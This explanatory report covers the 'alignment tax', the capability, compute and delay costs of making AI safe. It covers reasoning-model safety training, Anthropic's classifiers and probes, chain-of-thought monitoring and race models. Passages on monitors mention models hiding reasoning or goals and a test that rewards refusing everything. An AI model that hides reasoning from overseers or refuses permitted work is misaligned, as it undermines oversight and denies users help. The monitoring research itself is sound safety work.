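The researchers repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same base model, and tested them on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Direct refusals lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, by only 1 point, but that model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points with SafeChain and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

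Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and reasoning as seemingly unavoidable when developers add safety training after reasoning training, but they tested only one training recipe on three models that share an ancestor. A developer with more time could stop the safety training earlier or mix in reasoning problems, much as OpenAI mixed in ordinary text. The harm test Huang and colleagues used also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, and some of its questions are hardly dangerous, such as one asking for a Spanish swear word. SafeChain had reported that training on the same safety data sometimes improved reasoning, so the two teams disagree about whether it helps or hurts.

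Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes limiting each training update to changes that should, to a first approximation, preserve the model's general ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that a program can verify.

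These methods make sense if the conflict between safety and ability is confined to part of the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) offers some evidence that it is. Before any safety training, its researchers estimated how strongly the training would conflict with general ability in each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They divided the training data into four groups by predicted conflict and trained on each group separately. The groups with higher predicted conflict caused larger drops in score on a broad test of knowledge. Four groups are limited evidence of a trend, but if the pattern holds, a developer could protect the affected components or leave out the most damaging examples.

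Developers may lose less capability if they begin alignment earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea that models partly learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Adding synthetic text to the data a model learns from before any safety training improved the model's later behaviour, with what the paper calls a marginal effect on general ability. It also counts the difficulty of adopting a technique as part of the tax. The paper's technique needs no new algorithm or model design, only extra documents in the mixture a developer already uses.

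The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must reduce the other. This view fits the results better, since Anthropic's largest models in 2021 gained from their prompt and one of the reasoning models lost only one point with SafeChain, though its safety improved little.

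### The comparison behind the number

The size of a measured tax depends on the comparison. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines it as

*tax* = *score before safety training* − *score after safety training*,

where "before" means the model as it came out of pretraining, its long initial training on ordinary text. *SAVeR²* starts the clock later, with a model that has already had its reasoning training. Suppose a model scores 60 after pretraining, 75 after developers train it to be useful and 72 after they also train it to be safe. Measured from the pretrained model, the tax is −12, and alignment looks like a gift. Measured from the useful model, it is 3. A developer that wants to sell a capable product will consider the second figure, because it could have stopped at 75.

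An average alignment tax can also hide differences between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) looks only at harmless questions and compares each model with an unaligned version of itself in several languages, because models are often weaker in some languages even without safety training. Suppose a safety-trained model gives useful answers to 90% of harmless questions in English and 60% in Swahili. If its unaligned version managed 92% and 75%, safety training lowered the rate by 2 points in English and 15 in Swahili. If the unaligned version managed 92% and 61%, safety training lowered the Swahili rate by only 1 point, and the rest of the gap reflects the model's general weakness in Swahili. A company that tests only in English would measure a tax of 2 points in both cases.

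Two techniques are also hard to compare unless they reach the same level of safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a resource that a method needs to bring a model of a given capability from a stated starting point to a stated safety target. The resource could be safety-training data, computing power or lost capability. The results in *Safety Tax* don't show that SafeChain has a lower burden than direct refusals, because the model trained on SafeChain still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time, against 0.8% for the model trained on direct refusals. Someone would have to keep training on SafeChain until the rates matched and then compare the reasoning scores.

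### Paying in computation

Some safeguards check what a model does without changing the model, so they mostly add computation. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make, for example, a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the version announced in 2025 increased computation by 23.7%, more than double the 10% that worried Leike. It also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

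A year later, the computing overhead was about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced it in stages. The table gives each system's compute as a percentage of the older design's, and the share of real traffic it refused.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
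| One classifier that reads each answer alongside its request | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A classifier that read the answer alongside the request caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. The researchers then had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. Together with other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient version of the strong classifier accounted for a factor of 3, so much of the saving came from general engineering progress.

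In the final system, a small program called a probe replaces the lightweight classifier. It reads numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe in the final system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

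If the older design added 23.7% to the computing bill, a system that costs 3.5% as much adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because the stronger classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham's team ran its own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of real traffic. That would make the fall about a third. Both figures are small. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those may be correct.

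The classifiers are the best evidence that a serious safeguard can come to add very little overhead, but they address only a narrow danger. They stop people from extracting specific kinds of dangerous knowledge. They don't change the model's goals or detect hidden ones.

OpenAI has studied the cost of having an overseer read a model's written reasoning, a safeguard aimed more directly at misbehaviour by the model itself. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this works much better than watching only actions and final answers. Models that reason longer are also easier to monitor. OpenAI expected that larger models might be harder to monitor, because they can do more of their thinking internally, where an overseer can't read it.

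OpenAI trained a family of models with initial training that varied about 100-fold in computing power, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that reached the same level of ability. A developer that would have used a large model with little reasoning could usually replace it with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be roughly as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

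The company also uses the phrase for a small loss of ability, and a hypothetical example shows how the two meanings are related. Suppose the large model solves 70% of tasks with one unit of computation, and the small one needs three units to do the same. The tax is two extra units of computation. With three units, the large model might have solved 74%, so at equal computation the tax is 4 percentage points of ability.

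OpenAI doesn't reduce the tax to a single percentage, and its experiment has some weaknesses. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The tests resembled the training material, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also ignored how long users wait, and a smaller model that writes three times as much may take longer to finish. The experiment measures today's tax on readable reasoning, and the result is useful only while developers avoid training methods that make the reasoning misleading.

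A developer may be able to limit part of this tax to the cases that need it. In a result it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found that monitors did better when they asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint in its answer, and then read the new reasoning. A company could reserve these questions for suspicious cases, as Anthropic does with its stronger classifier.

### Development costs

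Alignment training can take little computation and still substantially reduce a model's performance. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, training on direct refusals took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and training on SafeChain took about fifteen. The ten-minute run lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points.

The full development tax is much larger. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He called the guess pretty rough, and later versions may have been cheaper because InstructGPT was the first system of its kind. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the same percentage would add $5–20 million before anyone used the aligned version.

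Anthropic's 1% leaves out all such spending. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final classifier system, about 43 weeks of full-time work for one person. They made about 198,000 attempts, and testers had already made about 1.5 million against the three earlier designs. The paper lists 29 authors and acknowledges further testing by outside organisations. It doesn't report what the staff time cost, which is normal for a research paper but means nobody outside the company can add up the whole tax.

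Some of this spending recurs. A probe reads one model's internal numbers, so a new model needs a new probe. The classifiers are based on written rules about particular dangers, so to cover another danger, developers have to write new rules, generate training data and test again.

### Why a 1% running cost can come with months of delay

The delay depends on how much work a company has to finish before release, not on what the model costs to run afterwards. Leike lists seven steps in the training that OpenAI used for InstructGPT:

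1. collecting prompts
2. collecting examples of good answers
3. training on those examples
4. collecting human comparisons between answers
5. training a model to predict the comparisons
6. reinforcement learning
7. human evaluation

Each step depends on earlier ones, and most need some repetition and debugging. If each of the seven steps takes two weeks, the process takes 14 weeks, even if the finished model is no more expensive to run than the original.

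Delaying a release can also cost far more than running a safeguard. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month and cost $50 million a month to run, until a rival's better model replaces it after 18 months. A safeguard that adds 1% to the computing bill costs $500,000 a month, or $9 million over the whole period. If the company holds the release back for three months to build and test the safeguard, it loses $150 million in earnings after computing costs and saves only $1.5 million on the safeguard. Counting only the computing bill would give a tax of 1% and miss almost all of the cost.

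Anthropic's classifiers show how a developer can trade one form of alignment tax for another, in this case higher running costs for a delay. The original version was available in early 2025 and added 23.7% to running costs. The version that added only 1% took about another year. A company that insisted on the lower figure before releasing a model would have waited that year, while one that released at once would have had the higher running costs in the meantime.

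Safety work doesn't always delay a release. Anthropic measured its final system's refusals for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which customers were already using, so the test didn't delay a release. Developers can also work on safeguards while the next model is training. Delay is hard to avoid when a developer can't start testing until the model is finished and won't release it until the tests succeed. Ten full-time testers would need just over four weeks to repeat Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing. If they found a serious flaw and the developer had to redesign the safeguard, they might need four more weeks.

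### Costs that nobody has measured

The measured alignment tax leaves out any capability a developer would lose by fixing failures that its safety tests missed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* makes this point about its own method. An undetected failure doesn't reduce a model's capabilities, but it leaves the model less aligned than it appears. Suppose two companies train the same model until fewer than 1% of test questions produce a harmful answer. One uses a weak test, stops after a week and loses 1 point of general ability. The other uses a much harder test, trains for two months and loses 5 points. The company with the weaker test will report the smaller tax, and its figure will be accurate for the target it chose. Low published figures therefore partly reflect how thoroughly developers looked for failures.

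The studies also leave out products that companies never release. A benchmark can compare two versions of a model, but it can't measure what a company gives up when it decides not to train a model because it couldn't make it safe, or when it removes a feature before launch. Researchers study techniques that are practical to try, so a safeguard that would triple the cost of a model or take three years to develop is unlikely to appear in these comparisons. The published studies therefore probably understate the cost of full alignment.

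Leike warned that more capable models will need new techniques, and nobody can measure the cost of those yet. Anthropic could train its classifiers because people can describe dangerous chemistry advice, and other AI systems can check an answer against that description. Work that people struggle to judge needs AI-assisted evaluation, and Leike said the infrastructure to do this well was still being developed.

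This kind of surprise has happened before. In 2021, Anthropic found that its largest models lost almost no performance when given a 4,600-word alignment prompt. Within four years, developers had a new way of making models better at reasoning, which also made the models in *Safety Tax* much more likely to answer harmful questions. One obvious fix then halved a model's reasoning score. Nobody could have estimated that loss from the 2021 figures, because the affected models didn't exist yet.

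## What models of a technology race predict about safety spending

Whether a developer pays the alignment tax depends on its rivals as well as on the size of the tax. Researchers study this with simplified games, in which each player's reward depends on what everyone chooses. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, but the same features of a race lower safety spending in several models.

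### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4.

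The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner's level is 0.4, the world faces a 60% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the loser took. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

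Suppose two teams have enmity 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable it is. Both begin at safety 0.9. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.9 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.006. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.75, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 25%, although neither team wanted to take that risk.

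The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams increase the danger because each one is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Enmity between teams also increases the danger by making it worse to lose.

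Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety 0.3 at enmity 1 and 0.6 at enmity 0.5. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

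Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but a larger field can be safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Buying safety and performance with the same chips

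In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team chooses how careful to be. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer must instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, and its safety determines the odds that it avoids a disaster, which would hurt everyone.

The size of the safety tax depends on a parameter, θ, which sets how much more computing power safety requires as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the safety that a given amount of computing power provides. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on that amount of safety. A negative θ corresponds to a negative alignment tax, where better performance reduces the computing power that safety requires, as when only safe systems do well with customers.

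Cheaper chips can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and a developer doubles both amounts. Its odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. When safety becomes harder to achieve that quickly as performance rises, a higher price for chips makes evenly matched developers safer, because they give up more performance than safety.

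Evenly matched rivals spend less on safety than a dominant developer because extra performance is worth more to them. If two developers each have a performance of 10, one that improves by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. For a developer with a performance of 100 against a rival's 10, the same improvement raises the chance from 90.9% to 91.7%, about a third of that gain. The dominant developer also has more to lose, since a disaster would destroy a prize it was very likely to win.

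A subsidy large enough to put one developer out of reach can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, but a moderate subsidy can increase it. This supports relying on one careful leader only if the lead is very large. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that a small advantage can be especially bad, since the developers behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor often backfires for the same reason.

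Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computing many examples but did not prove them. The result about huge subsidies also assumes that a developer cares only about winning. A dominant developer that values a more powerful system for its own sake would still be tempted to spend on performance.

### Two payoff tables

A smaller alignment tax can change the kind of game that two developers are playing. In an invented example, each developer would earn $70 million if safety cost nothing and there were no danger. The risk of a disaster costs each of them an expected $30 million if one developer cuts safety and $40 million if both do. The second developer to cut safety adds less to the expected loss because one disaster is enough to cause it. Paying the tax costs $20 million, and if only one developer pays, it also loses customers worth $20 million to the other.

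Developer A's result comes first in each cell, in millions of dollars.

| Tax of $20 million | B pays | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A cuts safety** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B pays, A earns 50 by paying and 60 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns nothing by paying and 30 by cutting. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut and earn 30 when they could have earned 50 by paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes competition between countries in these terms. Each country cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so one that pauses for safety loses ground at once, and both push alignment towards the lowest level they can get away with.

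Now suppose researchers halve the tax to $10 million. The payer's product is also closer to its rival's, so only $10 million worth of customers would switch.

| Tax of $10 million | B pays | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 60, 60 | 20, 50 |
| **A cuts safety** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

If A expects B to pay the alignment tax, A does better by paying too, with a payoff of 60 rather than 50. If A expects B to cut safety spending, A does better by cutting too, with 30 rather than 20. Both paying and both cutting are stable outcomes, and A should pay if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pay.

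With these numbers, each $1 million reduction in the tax lowers the confidence A needs in B by ten percentage points. A would have to be 90% sure that B would pay a $14 million tax, but only 10% sure at $6 million. Whatever B does, A should pay if the tax is below $5 million and cut safety spending if it is above $15 million. So if these developers trust each other, they don't need the overhead to be as close to zero as Christiano demands.

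The same three zones appear in a more elaborate game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which varies the danger instead of the tax. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe round advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development puts everything a company has earned at risk, but not its rival's earnings.

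A company that is always unsafe against an always-safe rival has an expected payoff of 121.6 if it survives, while two safe companies expect 59 each. The prize in this game is so large that, if each company must stick to one choice throughout, unsafe development by both is the only equilibrium until the chance of ruin reaches about 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both companies being safe and both being unsafe are each equilibria. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

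### Cheaper safety spent on speed

The second payoff table assumes developers keep building the same systems after safety gets cheaper, but they might build more dangerous ones. Suppose a developer sells a modest model with a 2% risk of disaster and withholds a stronger one because its risk is 10%. A new safety technique reduces the stronger model's risk to 3%. The developer decides the extra profit is worth one more percentage point of risk and releases the stronger model. Each model is at least as safe as before, but the risk to the world has risen from 2% to 3%. If the technique had reduced the stronger model's risk to 2%, the developer would have released a more capable model without making the world any safer.

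Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. In their model, two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

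The preliminary draft considers a case in which enmity is low and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has a risk of disaster below about 17% each time a state tries it, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state draws level, both use a weaker version. If engineers reduced the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would switch from caution to using their most powerful technology at once, and the overall chance of disaster would rise.

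Large safety improvements still help, because a technology with almost no risk is safe even if everyone rushes to use it. Small ones help most when the rivals are already reckless, because states with high enmity may use their most dangerous technology anyway. GovAI, the research organisation that hosts *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states the result more cautiously in its public abstract, where it says that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not deploying them.

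A developer that is behind may gamble when enmity is high and it has a decent chance of winning with what it already has. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the developer is hopelessly behind, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. This is consistent with Jensen and colleagues' finding that a small gap can be more dangerous than a tie, but the effect of catching up also depends on how much the trailing developer hates losing.

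GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets people explore a related scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to think about how to deploy and govern its results. It still considers safety research plausibly extremely important. Developers may respond to a safer technique by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation, but the size of this effect for real AI companies is unknown.

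### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the belief that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but competition gives them a reason to invest less in safety. They call this a collective action problem and propose four ways to make cooperation more likely. Each would change something in the payoff tables:

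- **Correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.** A company that wrongly believes its rivals are cutting corners will cut its own, even at a tax of $10 million.
- **Working together on shared research and engineering problems.** This can reduce the tax for everyone.
- **Opening more of AI development to oversight.** Companies can then check whether their rivals are paying.
- **Rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards.** This raises the payoff from paying, or lowers the payoff from cutting.

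A legal penalty would work like the last of these. With the $20 million tax, a fine of more than $10 million for cutting safety would turn the first table into a game of trust like the second, and a fine of more than $30 million would make paying the tax the better choice whatever the rival did.

Rivals can also reward and punish each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to top speed. Safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

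The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety. In one version, safety advances at half of top speed and a company gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. With the paper's growth rates of 2 and 1, if the disaster rate is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, the companies can sustain restraint but not an all-out race. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2 for a constant disaster rate. Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model because companies that stay within safe limits grow almost as fast as companies that race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, safer technology gives cautious states a reason to use a more dangerous version.

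In the middle range, each company holds back because its rival would start racing if it cheated. That threat is weaker if cheating is hard to see. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay between building a model and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a larger hidden lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, that knowing a rival is close is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other. When companies compete over several years, the same knowledge can help them maintain restraint.

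*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months when the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same limit on capability research for all three, it takes 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the world gets only part of the benefit.

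He found that forcing every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, a smaller reduction than slowing them all down would achieve. He assumes that half of normal safety learning comes with time, without dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power speeds up learning by only about 60%. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and the results change with them. But if his assumption about learning is roughly right, delay is the most valuable part of the alignment tax.

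Gan attributes most of the haste to competition for commercial leadership. Companies also rush because each counts only its own share of the harm its speed causes. He notes that both motives would disappear if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, since nobody could get ahead and each company's research would advance them all. In practice, companies release their findings more slowly and less completely.

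A leader could also offer a rival something in return for leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of lead. If the two are too close, the leader's discoveries would strengthen a serious competitor.

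### Do the assumptions fit 2025 and 2026?

Most of these models give the winner a single large prize. AI companies currently share a market and earn money without winning outright, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model than to *Racing to the Precipice*. But if AI systems that help build their successors give one company a lasting lead, the race will become more like a contest with one winner.

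Safety in these models also depends on the players believing in the danger. If a developer in the tables put its expected loss from cutting safety at $5 million instead of $30 million, it would cut even with a tax of $4 million, because cutting would save it the tax and win it $4 million of customers. So a government or company that dismissed the danger could make the first table the right one, however cheap alignment became. Jensen and colleagues let developers disagree about how hard safety is, but the simpler models don't.

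The public statements of 2026 can't show which table is closer to the truth. Fudenberg and Koh point out that other leaders of American AI companies, including Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, voiced support after Amodei called for slower development. But in both tables, each developer would rather both paid than both cut, so a company would support a joint slowdown even if it planned to cheat. A better test is whether companies pay once they can see their rivals paying. The voluntary White House accord doesn't test this for speed, because it sets no limit on how fast companies develop. Gan argues that the accord's audits could still reduce risk, but that the accord won't slow the race because each company gains as much as before from going faster.

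Some alignment work improves the product, so safety doesn't always compete with performance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier might invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The paper covers harms that customers can often notice, such as toxic answers and misinformation, so it is weak evidence about incentives to prevent hidden goals.

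Companies also know less about each other than some race models assume. They can compare released products, but each has internal AI models that its rivals haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh expect restraint to be harder in this situation.

Many of the models have two identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends this as a fair picture of the United States and China, while accepting that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. It also takes the speed of safety learning as given and equal for everyone. But that speed depends partly on how much each developer spends on safety, and a developer that has spent little may not know how much danger it is in.

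## How long a lead lasts against fast followers

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can spend its lead on safety work. How long the lead lasts depends on its length and on how much the work slows the developer down. Let *L* be the lead in months and *f* the slowdown as a fraction of normal speed. If rivals keep going at normal speed, the leader loses *f* months of its lead every month, so the lead is gone after

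*L* / *f* months.

A 4-month lead lasts 4 / 0.2 = 20 months under a 20% slowdown. In that time the leader makes 16 months of normal progress and its rival makes 20, which closes the gap. A full pause is a 100% slowdown, so each month of pause uses up one month of the lead. The table gives the number of months before a rival catches up.

| Lead | 10% slowdown | 20% slowdown | 50% slowdown | Full pause |
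|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 40 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 months | 70 | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| 13 months | 130 | 65 | 26 | 13 |

Across each row, the leader gives up the same amount of progress. A 7-month lead covers 7 months of lost progress, whether the company loses them all at once or over three years. Spreading the loss out suits work that needs calendar time, such as writing standards or watching how people use a model, but the company's systems keep improving meanwhile. After 20 months at a 20% slowdown, the company has to align a system 16 months more advanced than the one it started with. A pause keeps the system unchanged while people study it, but gives them much less time.

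Safety measures that cause little delay barely reduce a developer's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by maybe 1–2%. If that meant a 2% slowdown, a 7-month lead would last 350 months, or about 29 years. But Yudkowsky's careful project needs a lead of about a year, and Amodei's extra time for alignment needs a lead of one to two years, unless rivals slow down too.

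### Gaps between developers

No single company seems to have a 12-month lead. Amodei says that leads among the top American companies are rarely more than a few months, and test scores support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025 with 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later with 147.1, though o3's score was within Gemini's margin of error. That November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, about three and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0. A careful American company acting alone might therefore be able to pause for about three months without losing its lead.

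American companies acting together would have more time before followers caught up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap changes in jumps because developers release models only every few months. In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, not far behind xAI's Grok 4 at 147.4. By December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had released more models that scored no higher, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

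A rival's strong release can erase a developer's lead in one skill but leave it months ahead in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. But Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that an American and British government assessment had put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A careful developer has to care most about the dangerous skills.

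These figures are an imperfect guide to how long a leader could wait, because they cover only released models and look backwards. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the gap is usually measured as the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the leader took seven months to cover that ground and the follower could do it in five, the measured gap is seven months, but the leader has only five months before the follower reaches today's frontier.

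There is some evidence that followers are getting quicker. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis found that the time open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model of each generation halved from one generation to the next.

### How followers save effort

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up. It could invent better methods faster than the leader, but he doubts it will, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay more for researchers. DeepSeek has made important discoveries about efficiency, but its rivals can use them too.

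Copying the leader's methods is more promising. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Knowing that a method works lets a follower skip ideas that would have failed. But the follower still has to train a new model, and if that takes three months, the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

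Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, which means training on those models' answers. This lets a follower skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Leading companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

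Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

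A smaller model can gain only part of a larger model's ability through distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA science questions, while a distilled model of roughly similar size scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Developers usually still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it.

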